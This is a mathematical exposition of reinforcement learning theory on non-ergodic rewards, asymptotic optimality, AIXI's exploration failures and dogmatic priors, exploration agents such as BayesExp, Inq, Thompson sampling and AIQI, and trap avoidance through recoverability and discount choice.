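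The standard example of non-ergodic rewards is a repeated coin toss. A player starts with 100 and gains 50 per cent of the current total on heads or loses 40 per cent on tails. The expected total grows by 5 per cent per round, because $(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05$. But a typical run has about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies the total by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. The total in a typical run therefore shrinks by about 5 per cent per round, because $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$.

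After two rounds the four equally likely totals are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, although three of the four players have lost money. After 1,000 rounds the mean is about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$, while the typical player has about $10^{-21}$ left. About one player in 7,000 is ahead, and the mean comes from a tiny fraction of those players.

If the player may stake just a fraction $F$ of the total each round, the mean grows by a factor of $1 + 0.05F$, which is highest when $F = 1$. The typical growth factor is

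$$\sqrt{(1 + 0.5F)(1 - 0.4F)} = \sqrt{1 + 0.1F - 0.2F^2},$$

which is highest when $F = 0.25$. A player who always stakes a quarter typically gains 0.6 per cent per round and has about 50,000 after 1,000 rounds. This is the Kelly criterion, a betting rule from 1956 that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth.

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) let proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, choose the stake. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran its policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds. Median final wealth was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. Over a million runs, the mean rose to about 48,010 because the larger sample included more of the rare lucky runs. They then trained PPO with the change in the logarithm of wealth as its reward. Over 100 runs, the median was 5,645 and the mean 15,883. The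 first policy did better on mean wealth, the measure it was trained on, but nearly every player using it was ruined.

The 2026 paper concludes that expected reward is a poor objective for anyone who cares how a single agent fares. The coin toss supports a narrower conclusion, that wealth is a poor reward when gains and losses multiply. In the successful experiment, PPO still maximised an expected value, but of a different reward. Baumann and colleagues note that switching to long-run average reward would not help, because that objective also takes an expected value first. The example can't arise in this form in Leike's setting, because he requires rewards between 0 and 1 and wealth can grow without limit.

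### The delivery robot

The 2026 paper opens with another example. A robot earns 100 points per delivery minus 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, but each trip carries a 1 per cent chance that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. If a fatal trip counts as zero, the direct route earns $0.99 \times 90 = 89.1$ points per trip on average, against 80 for the safe one. Baumann and colleagues use this example to show that averages can mislead, because a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

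But 89.1 is the expected reward for a trip that the robot is still there to make. The ordinary expected total also takes into account that a destroyed robot earns nothing on later trips. Over $n$ trips, the direct route has an expected total of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} 90 \times 0.99^k = 8910\,(1 - 0.99^n),$$

and the safe route has $80n$. After 22 trips the direct route is still ahead, by 1,767 points to 1,760. After 23 the safe route leads by 1,840 to 1,839, and after 100 by 8,000 to 5,649. However long the robot works, the expected total for the direct route never exceeds 8,910.

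These figures compare equal numbers of trips, but the direct route takes half the time. For equal working time, the safe route overtakes the direct one in expected reward at about 1,900 steps, enough time for 95 safe trips or 190 attempted direct ones. Expected reward therefore favours the safe route for any robot that works long enough. If the number of trips is fixed in advance, the best plan is to take the safe route until 11 trips are left and then switch to the direct one, because little future reward is then left to lose.

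With discounting, the choice depends on how heavily the robot discounts later trips. If the discount factor is $\gamma$ per trip, the expected unnormalised total, counted from the first trip, is $89.1/(1 - 0.99\gamma)$ for the direct route and $80/(1-\gamma)$ for the safe one. The safe route is better when $\gamma$ is above about 0.92. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the totals are 817 and 800, so the robot takes the direct route on every trip and has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 trips.

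## Learning to act optimally without ergodicity

If some mistakes are permanent, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret in every environment. Researchers therefore usually settle for a weaker goal, which is that the agent eventually acts as well as possible from the history it has reached. For a policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$, the value gap at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

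The gap lies between 0 and 1 if rewards do. A policy is asymptotically optimal over a class of environments if, in each of them, the gap converges to zero on the histories the policy produces.

### Four forms of asymptotic optimality

Histories are random, so the gap can converge in several senses. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak form of asymptotic optimality, and Leike compares them with two others.

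| Form | Condition, for every environment in the class |
|---|---|
| Strong | $\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1 |
| In mean | $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t] \to 0$ |
| In probability | for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that $\Delta_t > \varepsilon$ goes to 0 |
| Weak | $(\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_t)/t \to 0$ with probability 1 |

The strong form implies the other three. Convergence in mean and in probability are equivalent because the gap is never larger than 1. If the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$, its mean is at most $\varepsilon + \delta$.

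The weak form allows infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as the fraction of steps they take up goes to zero. In one of Leike's examples, one slot machine always pays 1 and another never pays. The agent plays the bad machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good one at all other steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the gap is at least 0.01 at each bad step, so it doesn't converge to zero. Nothing here is random, so the gap doesn't converge to zero in mean either. But the agent makes only 20 bad plays in the first million steps, and the average gap goes to zero.

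Convergence in mean allows bad mistakes if their probability goes to zero, and it doesn't imply the weak form. Suppose time is divided into blocks, each twice as long as the one before. Independently for each block, the gap is 1 throughout the $n$th block with probability $1/n$, and 0 otherwise. The expected gap goes to zero. But $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ is infinite, so with probability 1 the gap is 1 in infinitely many blocks, and at the end of each of those blocks the average gap so far is at least $\tfrac12$.

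All four forms count an agent in a trap as optimal.

### Why exploration has to last a whole horizon

In a simplified version of an example by Lattimore and Hutter, an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ has two levers. In environment A, the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 and the right lever gives nothing. Environment B$_k$ is the same until step $k$. After that, the first 28 pulls in a run of right pulls give nothing, and every further pull in the run gives a reward of 1. Always pulling right from then on has a value of $0.99^{28} \approx 0.755$, compared with 0.5 for always pulling left.

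An agent that stops after 28 right pulls hasn't learned which environment it is in, because both give zero reward up to that point. Past tests don't rule out a later prize either, since it may become available at any step. To be asymptotically optimal in A and in every B$_k$, the agent must therefore make runs of 29 right pulls infinitely often. Leike states the general rule that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often for an entire effective horizon.

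If the true environment is A, testing lowers the agent's value. An agent about to make 29 right pulls has a value of at most $0.5 \times 0.99^{29} \approx 0.374$, which is a gap of at least 0.126. A deterministic policy that never stops testing has this gap infinitely often. If it stops testing at some step $k$, it never finds the prize in B$_k$, and its gap in that environment stays at 0.255 or more. Lattimore and Hutter used an argument of this kind to prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable deterministic environments, for any computable discount function.

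The weak form is easier to achieve because the agent can test less and less often. Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly asymptotically optimal policy for geometric discounting. But with $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$, half the remaining discount weight lies within the next $t$ steps. A test that begins at step 1,000 and covers this half lasts until step 2,000, so it takes up half of the agent's steps so far. Under this discount function, no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.

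No computable deterministic policy learns to act optimally in every computable environment, whatever the discount function. A program can compute the policy's next action, so there is a computable environment that gives reward 0 for that action and 1 for every other. In this environment, the gap between the optimal value and the policy's value is always 1.

### Bayesian agents in ergodic MDPs

Hutter proved in his 2005 book on AIXI that an agent that maximises value under a mixture over finite ergodic MDPs is strongly asymptotically optimal in that class if its effective horizon grows without limit. This doesn't conflict with the lever example, because B$_k$ can never return to the time before step $k$ and so is not ergodic.

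The proof compares the Bayesian policy $\pi_\xi^*$ with a series of simpler policies. For each $t$, the policy $\pi_t$ ignores everything that happened before step $t$, explores from scratch and then exploits what it has found. Write $w(\nu \mid h)$ for the weight of candidate $\nu$ after history $h$. All values below are values after $h$:

$$w(\mu \mid h)\big(V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{\pi_\xi^*}\big) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\big(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\pi_\xi^*}\big) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\big(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\pi_t}\big).$$

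The first inequality holds because the left side is one term of the sum and no term is negative. The second holds because $\pi_\xi^*$ has the highest weighted average value of all policies, so replacing it with $\pi_t$ cannot reduce the average gap. If the gap of $\pi_t$ goes to zero in every candidate, so does the right side. With probability 1, the weight of the true environment stays above some positive number, so the Bayesian agent's gap goes to zero too.

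Ergodicity ensures that $\pi_t$ has a small gap, because whatever the Bayesian agent did before step $t$, $\pi_t$ can still reach every state and learn all it needs in a number of steps that doesn't grow with $t$. The weaker kind of ergodicity, in which some policy connects any two states, is enough. If the environment had traps, the agent might already be in one or might fall into one while exploring from scratch, so the gap of $\pi_t$ might not vanish.

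As the horizon grows, a fixed period of exploration takes up a smaller share of the remaining discount weight. With $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$, 2 million steps of exploration take up only about 0.2 per cent of that weight when the agent is a billion steps old, whereas with $\gamma = 0.99$ they take up practically all of it at any age. Leike notes that the theorem fails for bounded horizons, where a bad prior can keep the agent from exploring even in ergodic MDPs.

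### Why AIXI stops exploring

AIXI's environment class contains far more than ergodic MDPs. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal over all computable stochastic environments, but Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. His refutation applies to every agent that maximises expected reward under a fixed prior, as long as the prior gives positive weight to every computable environment.

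Leike's version of the proof uses a deterministic environment $\mu$ with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever starts a period without reward, after which the agent can choose again. If this period begins at step $t$, it lasts long enough that at most a fraction $1/t$ of the discount weight lies beyond it.

1. Suppose the Bayesian agent pulls the right lever infinitely often. Whenever it does so at step $t$, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$.
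2. The agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the truth. So at late steps where it is about to pull the right lever, it expects almost no reward.
3. But its estimate can never fall below $w(\mu)/2$ when it has a choice of levers. The observations never contradict $\mu$, so the weight of $\mu$ never drops below its prior weight $w(\mu)$. In $\mu$, always pulling left has a value of 0.5, and an agent that maximises value under the mixture must expect at least $w(\mu) \times 0.5$.

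These statements contradict each other, so the agent stops pulling the right lever after some step $t_0$. If we change the environment so that the right lever gives a reward of 1 on every step after $t_0$, the agent never finds out, and its gap stays at 0.5. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent eventually decides that further exploration isn't worth the reward it expects to lose.

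### Dogmatic priors

Orseau's result holds for every prior, but it only shows that the agent fails in some environment. Leike, in joint work with Hutter, found priors under which AIXI behaves badly almost everywhere. Choose any computable deterministic policy $\pi$, however foolish, and a small number $\varepsilon$. The construction then has three steps:

1. For every candidate $\nu$, define a punishing twin $\rho_\nu$. It behaves exactly like $\nu$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. From the agent's first deviation on, it pays 0 forever. Because $\pi$ is computable, the twin belongs to AIXI's class.
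2. Let $\rho$ be the mixture of all the twins, each with the weight that its original had in $\xi$.
3. Use the new mixture $\xi' = \varepsilon\,\xi + (1-\varepsilon)\,\rho$. Every environment still has a positive weight, so this is a legitimate prior for AIXI.

While the agent follows $\pi$, a candidate and its twin make identical predictions, so no observation can change the balance between $\xi$ and $\rho$, and the twins keep a proportion $1-\varepsilon$ of the agent's belief. The expected value of deviating is at most $\varepsilon \times 1 + (1-\varepsilon) \times 0 = \varepsilon$, so the agent follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent can stay forever with a policy that reliably earns 0.02 per step, even if another action would earn 1.

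For example, suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this prior averages a reward of 1/3 per bit, while random guessing averages 1/2. This problem affects farsighted agents. An agent that looks just one step ahead avoids it, because it loses no immediate reward by deviating when it expects the prescribed guess to be wrong. The punishment for deviating can also be temporary, since with $\gamma = 0.99$, 459 steps without reward are nearly as bad as a permanent trap.

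The choice of universal Turing machine determines the prior, so a dogmatic prior amounts to an odd programming language. For pure prediction, the choice of language matters little because it changes the bound on the total error only by a constant, but there is no such result for AIXI. Requiring that ordinary programs not become much longer would not exclude dogmatic languages. By Leike's calculation, one with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs.

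### Pareto optimality and the remaining case for AIXI

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike showed that if the class of environments contains all computable ones, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always repeats the same action. If a policy $\tilde\pi$ dominated $\pi$, there would be a history after which $\pi$ takes some action α with a higher probability than $\tilde\pi$ does. Consider an environment that reproduces the percepts of this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes α and 0 forever if it doesn't. This environment is computable, and $\pi$ does better in it than $\tilde\pi$, so $\tilde\pi$ can't dominate $\pi$.

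AIXI still earns the highest average reward under its own prior. This is equivalent to the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter intelligence measure with the same prior, which averages an agent's value over environments and gives simpler ones more weight. But if the measure uses a different prior, AIXI can score close to the minimum when its own prior is a suitable dogmatic one. Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence and that no objective result remains to support Hutter's expectation of universal optimality.

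AIXI does learn the value of its own policy, and the inequality behind Hutter's theorem also applies to histories that another policy produced. If that policy explored enough, AIXI can take over from it and act nearly optimally.

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, found that AIXI's gap also goes to zero if, from some time on, the optimal value under its mixture is never lower than the true optimal value. The agent's estimate of its own value converges to the truth, so an agent that keeps expecting at least the true optimum must eventually come close to getting it. Their example is a line of six positions, where the start gives a reward of 0, the next four give $-1$, and the far end gives either 1 or $-1$. The agent may never find it worthwhile to check the far end, but it will if it also considers a third environment with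 a huge reward there. Mistaken optimism can thus make up for a lack of exploration, but nothing guarantees that a given universal prior will be optimistic enough.

It is also debatable whether AIXI ought to be asymptotically optimal, because an agent that meets this standard has to investigate possible traps.

### Adding exploration to AIXI

In 2013 Tor Lattimore proposed BayesExp, which adds periods of pure exploration to a Bayesian agent. These periods aim at information gain, which is the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which candidate is true. BayesExp uses a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that slowly decreases to zero, and repeats the following:

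- If some policy has an expected information gain above $\varepsilon_t$ over the effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$, the agent follows the most informative policy for that whole horizon.
- Otherwise it takes one step of the policy that maximises expected reward under the mixture, as AIXI would.

An agent can't expect to gain more information than it initially lacks. If its initial uncertainty is 20 bits and the threshold stays at 0.01 bits, it can expect at most about 2,000 periods of exploration. At 459 steps each, these take at most about 918,000 steps, which is a vanishing fraction of an infinite lifetime. With a falling threshold, the exploration time up to step $t$ is roughly proportional to $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class if this ratio grows more slowly than $t$. A suitable threshold exists whenever the effective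 horizon grows more slowly than $t$.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives a variant with the same kind of guarantee. A program can find this variant's actions in the limit, by making guesses that eventually stop changing.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent called Inq that achieves the strong form in all computable stochastic environments, for any discount function with a bounded horizon. The impossibility theorem for deterministic policies doesn't apply to Inq because Inq explores at random. The value gap is an expectation over the agent's future random choices, so an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ can explore infinitely often while its expected future loss goes to zero.

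A random single action wouldn't be enough to find the prize in B$_k$, so Inq considers "expeditions" of every length $m$. Each is the most informative plan for the next $m$ steps. At each step, Inq takes the action that a given expedition prescribes with probability

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. It considers expeditions that began at earlier steps as well as new ones, and if it picks none of them, it acts as AIXI would. Because Inq decides afresh at every step, it never commits itself to a long and costly detour. But it always has some chance of completing any expedition that still promises information. If the expected gain from some expedition didn't go to zero, the agent would gain an infinite amount of information in total, which is impossible because its prior has finite entropy. So Inq eventually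 predicts the results of every plan of a given length accurately, and can pick the best one.

The guarantee gives no useful time limit. For an expedition of 29 steps, the probability at each step is at most $1/25{,}230$, so the chance of completing it through these draws alone is below $10^{-127}$.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between uncertain options, explores without calculating information gain. In Leike's version, the agent draws one candidate environment at random, with each candidate's probability equal to its current weight. It follows that candidate's optimal policy for an effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$, where $\varepsilon_t$ decreases to zero, and then draws again.

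Leike proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in every countable class of environments that contains the true one. Unlike the theorem for BayesExp, this one places no condition on how fast the horizon grows. The idea is to divide the candidates into three groups at each draw:

- Some candidates have an optimal policy that is also nearly optimal in the true environment. If the agent draws one of these, it acts well.
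- Some promise more reward than the true environment can provide. If the agent draws one of these, it gets less than the candidate predicted, and the candidate loses weight.
- Some promise less than the true optimum. Drawing one of these may teach the agent nothing, because the true environment may behave exactly as predicted under that policy. But when the agent draws a good candidate instead, it earns more than these pessimistic ones allow, and they lose weight.

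The true environment is a good candidate and its weight doesn't vanish, so the agent keeps drawing good candidates. In the long run, the misleading ones lose their weight. This reasoning works well for deterministic environments, but in stochastic ones low rewards may just be bad luck. Leike's full proof instead bounds how much the remaining candidates' predictions can differ under the agent's policy.

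Random draws also overcome a dogmatic prior. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about one draw in a hundred comes from the original mixture $\xi$, and the agent then acts without trying to avoid the punishment. It learns that the punishment is imaginary or, if the punishment is real, ends up in the trap.

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it commits to each environment it samples. Leike describes an environment where the agent must repeatedly take two exploratory steps in a row. After the first step, turning back would be optimal in the true environment, but the agent takes the second step too. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent's value at that point is at least about 0.005 below the optimal value, and this happens infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike's thesis leaves that question open.

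An asymptotically optimal agent can also lose more reward early on than one that is not. In another of Leike's examples, the agent has $n+1$ slot machines. The first always pays $1-\varepsilon$, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. The $n$ candidate environments differ only in which machine pays 1. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the Bayesian agent plays the first machine forever and loses $\varepsilon n$ over $n$ steps. Thompson sampling, with a new draw after every play, tries about half of the other machines before it finds the best one, and loses about $n/2$.

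For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the Bayesian agent loses 1 over the first 1,000 steps, while the agent that searches loses about 500. The Bayesian agent's total loss catches up only after 500,000 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the Bayesian agent is right not to search, because each failed try loses nearly 1 in reward, while even a search certain to succeed would add only 0.001 per step, or about 0.1 in total after discounting.

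### Optimistic agents

UCRL2 explores by acting as if it were in the most favourable MDP consistent with its data. Sunehag and Hutter extend this principle to general environments with geometric discounting. In the simplest case, the agent has a finite class of deterministic candidate environments. It picks the one in which it could achieve the highest value and follows the optimal policy for that environment until a percept contradicts it. Then it discards that environment and picks again.

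With a finite class, contradictions must eventually end. From then on, the agent receives exactly the reward its current candidate predicts. The true environment is still in the class and allows no more reward than this, so the agent is acting optimally. It may still be wrong about what other actions would do, but they cannot be better. The gap is exactly zero from some step on, which is stronger than strong asymptotic optimality. A deterministic agent can achieve this because the class is finite, whereas the lever example needs infinitely many environments B$_k$.

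The number of errors is also bounded, because errors can occur only within one effective horizon before a contradiction. With 1,000 candidates and $\gamma = 0.99$, there are at most 999 contradictions and the effective horizon is 459 steps, so the gap exceeds 0.01 on at most $999 \times 459$ steps, or about 460,000.

A bound proportional to the number of candidates is of little use for large classes, so Sunehag and Hutter also consider candidates made up of separate laws, each of which predicts part of the next percept. If an observation consists of 20 fixed but unknown bits, there are over a million possible environments but only 40 laws, two for each bit. Each contradiction rules out a law and every environment that contains it, so at most 20 contradictions can occur, instead of a million.

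Observations can make a stochastic candidate unlikely but rarely rule it out, so the agent discards a candidate once the probability it assigned to the history falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest probability assigned by any remaining candidate. With probability at least $1 - z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$, the agent never discards the true environment and its gap converges to zero. For 1,000 candidates and $z = 10^{-5}$, this probability is at least 0.99. For a countable class, the agent starts with a few candidates and gradually adds more.

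Sunehag and Hutter consider pure exploration, as in BayesExp, irrational. Suppose one option has a value between 0 and 0.3, and another between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that only seeks information may try the first because it is more uncertain, although even its best case is worse than the other's worst case. An optimistic agent would never choose the first, but it would choose an option worth between 0.2 and 0.85 over both. They also suggest an optimistic version of AIXI that uses several universal Turing machines at once and acts on whichever resulting mixture gives the highest expected value. Then only one of the mixtures needs to be optimistic at every late step.

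### AIQI and Self-AIXI

All these agents predict what the environment will do and plan on that basis. AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which *A Model-Free Universal AI* introduced in February 2026, predicts only its own future reward. It works as follows:

1. For each possible action, a Bayesian mixture predicts the return, which is the discounted and normalised reward over the next $H$ steps if the agent takes this action and then continues with its usual policy. AIQI rounds returns down to a multiple of $1/M$.
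2. With probability $1-\tau$, AIQI takes the action with the highest expected return. Otherwise it picks an action at random.
3. After $H$ steps, it knows the actual return and adjusts the weights of the predictors in the mixture.

The delay in the third step means the most recent returns are always unknown. AIQI therefore uses $N$ mixtures in turn, with $N$ at least as large as $H$. Each mixture uses a copy of the history that includes the return only at every $N$th step.

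For any $\varepsilon > 0$, one can choose the settings so that the gap eventually stays at or below $\varepsilon$ with probability 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem allows an average of at most one random action per 10,000 steps. It also requires 10,000 levels of return, a return horizon of 917 steps and 1,307 mixtures. AIQI never stops taking random actions, so the gap need not go to zero, but they ensure that it keeps learning about actions it wouldn't otherwise take.

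The proof first shows that the predictions become accurate for the agent's own policy. AIQI nearly always takes the action with the highest predicted value, so changing a single action can hardly improve its policy. The proof then bounds the gap to the optimal policy by the discounted sum of these small one-step losses over the next $L$ steps, plus $\gamma^L$ for everything later. AIQI also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value in the mixture $\xi$, which AIXI attains by definition.

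The theorem requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the class of predictors must contain the true distribution of AIQI's returns. AIXI similarly needs its class to contain the true environment, but AIQI's condition is circular because its returns depend on its actions, which depend on its predictors. A reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, provides a class that meets the condition.

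If another policy produced the history, AIQI learns what actions are worth under that policy, which may be a poor guide to how AIQI itself should act. *A Model-Free Universal AI* gives cases where AIXI would learn to act optimally from such a history and AIQI would not.

AIQI builds on Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI has one mixture over environments and another over policies, which it uses to predict its own behaviour. It uses both to estimate the value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, so it doesn't need AIXI's search through all future plans. The original optimality proof relied on strong assumptions, which Cole Wyeth criticised in 2025 as unjustified. *A Model-Free Universal AI* removes them by adding random actions at a fixed rate, as in AIQI. If the mixtures include the true environment and the agent's policy, this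 version of Self-AIXI is also asymptotically optimal, up to an error that depends on the rate of random actions.

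## Mistakes that cannot be undone: recoverability and outside help

An asymptotically optimal agent eventually acts as well as its situation allows, but its earlier actions may have made that situation permanently worse. Regret includes the reward lost this way, and a small example shows that no agent can keep regret low in every environment.

### Heaven or hell

Leike takes the example from Hutter's 2005 book. An agent stands in front of two doors. In the first environment, the left door leads to hell, where every reward is 0 forever, and the right door leads to heaven, where every reward is 1 forever. In the second environment, the doors are swapped.

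If the agent goes left, its regret after $m$ steps is $m$ in the first environment and 0 in the second. If it goes right, its regret is 0 in the first and $m$ in the second. Choosing at random doesn't help, because an agent that goes left with probability $p$ has an expected regret of $pm$ in the first environment and $(1-p)m$ in the second. These add up to $m$, so at least one is $m/2$ or more.

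Each environment has only three states, the agent can see which one it is in, and a very short program can compute what happens. So three of the four standard assumptions hold, and the lack of ergodicity alone makes low regret impossible. A better learning algorithm wouldn't help, because the agent gets its first evidence when it is too late to use it.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a variant in which one action gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is, while the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. An agent that happens to choose correctly at the first step then knows which action is safe, but if its algorithm keeps trying random actions, it will still end up in the trap. Kosoy points out that this is typical of algorithms whose guarantees don't count earlier errors, and that in sufficiently general classes of environments, such algorithms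 eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Any guarantee of low regret therefore needs a further assumption. Researchers have either restricted the environment so that mistakes lose the agent little reward in the long run, or given the agent outside help.

### The trap dilemma

Asymptotic optimality is achievable in general environments because it compares the agent only with the best policy from the history it has reached. In the heaven-or-hell example, no policy does better than any other once the agent is in hell, and every policy is optimal by this standard from the second step on.

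Asymptotic optimality gives the agent no reason to avoid traps. It even requires the agent to investigate them, since what looks like a trap might contain a large reward. An agent therefore either ends up in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. Leike credits this formulation to the philosopher Toby Ord.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a formal version of this dilemma in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then any given event, such as the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event remains accessible if the agent keeps returning to a situation that a program can recognise from the history, and in which a certain computable policy, followed for $k$ steps, would cause the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$.

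The theorem assumes that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1, the highest possible value. The proof is easiest to follow when the dangerous policy consists of a single action:

1. Suppose the agent takes this action in the recurring situation only 10 times and never again.
2. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent takes the action for the 11th time, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable too, so the agent has to be asymptotically optimal in it.
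3. Each time the situation recurs, the optimal value in the second environment is 1, while the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap never closes, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The agent must therefore take the action infinitely often.
4. Each time, the event happens with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The chance that it has not happened after $n$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero.

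With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the chance of surviving 459 tries is below 1 per cent. The proof extends to policies of any length by induction. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because it requires the dangerous situation to recur on a positive fraction of all steps. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all behave this way even if their value approaches 1.

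The theorem doesn't establish that the second outcome, where destruction becomes inaccessible, is bad. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a person or an autopilot with no means of destroying itself must have lost many other abilities. They accept that the word doesn't fit a chess program. It also wouldn't fit a robot in a place where someone has fenced off every cliff. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children, whose parents try to keep the surroundings nearly safe to explore until the children know enough to judge dangers.

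AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not apply to it. Cohen and colleagues use a small Bayesian agent to show why exploration can stop. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the good reward never coming and 1/4 to its being available from the start, and spreads the rest over later steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying the second action at the start is worth $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875$, which is more than 0.5. After a failed try at step 100, the probability that the good reward will ever come has fallen to 1/103, and another try is worth less than 0.46. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring at that point. But such an agent could still reach a trap before it stops exploring.

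### Recoverability

Leike restricts the environment instead. An environment $\mu$ is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi} \left| \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_\mu^*}\big[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\big[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})\big] \right| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

Both terms are optimal values at step $t$. In the first, the agent has followed the optimal policy $\pi_\mu^*$ from the beginning. In the second, it has followed some other policy $\pi$, possibly the worst one, and switches to the optimal policy at step $t$. The difference is the value lost by switching late, and the condition requires it to shrink to zero. In the heaven-or-hell example it stays at 1. A dead end that gives as much reward as the rest of the environment does not violate the condition, since the condition compares only values.

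Leike proved that an agent's regret grows more slowly than $m$ if the environment is recoverable and the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. The theorem also requires positive discount weights that never increase and an effective horizon that grows more slowly than $t$.

The proof first compares the agent with any other policy at a late step $t$. By recoverability, the optimal value is nearly the same on average whichever of the two has acted so far. By asymptotic optimality, the agent nearly achieves it. The other policy can therefore be ahead by at most a small $\varepsilon$ in expected discounted future reward from some step $t_0$ on. A lemma then converts this into a bound on undiscounted reward:

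$$R_m \le \varepsilon m + (1-\varepsilon)\,t_0 + \varepsilon + H_m(\varepsilon)\,\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose $t_0$ is 10,000, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the effective horizon is 459 steps. After a million steps the regret is at most about $10{,}000 + 9{,}900 + 468 = 20{,}368$, or 0.02 per step. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes, the average regret goes to zero.

Each condition on the discount function prevents a problem. If some steps have no weight, or much less than others, the agent may accept large losses on those steps. If the horizon grows in proportion to $t$, the agent may repeatedly spend a constant fraction of its life exploring.

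Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class. Without recoverability, even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret. Suppose one door gives a reward of 1 for 459 steps and then nothing, while another gives 0.5 forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first door has a value of 0.99, so the optimal policy takes it. After 10,000 steps, the policy has earned 459, but it would have earned 5,000 by taking the second door.

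### Why the discount function matters

Recoverability depends on the discount function as well as the environment. Suppose only the room at one end of a corridor gives a reward of 1, and a bad policy has led the agent to the other end, 50 steps away. The agent can walk back, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ the delay reduces the value by $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39 per cent. This loss is as large after a million steps as after a hundred, so the corridor is not recoverable.

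Under geometric discounting, an environment is recoverable only if the agent can undo its mistakes faster and faster as time passes, or if mistakes have no lasting effect. Slot machines qualify, because playing the wrong one has no effect on later plays, but most environments where the agent has to travel any distance do not.

Leike suggests the weights $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ instead. The remaining weight $\Gamma_t$ is then about $2e^{-\sqrt{t}}$, so the 50-step walk loses about $1 - e^{-(\sqrt{t+50}-\sqrt{t})}$ of the value. This is 22 per cent at step 10,000, 2.5 per cent at step 1,000,000 and 0.25 per cent at step 100,000,000. The effective horizon for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ also grows, but only in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, so the theorem applies. At step 1,000,000 the horizon is about 9,200 steps, less than 1 per cent of the agent's age.

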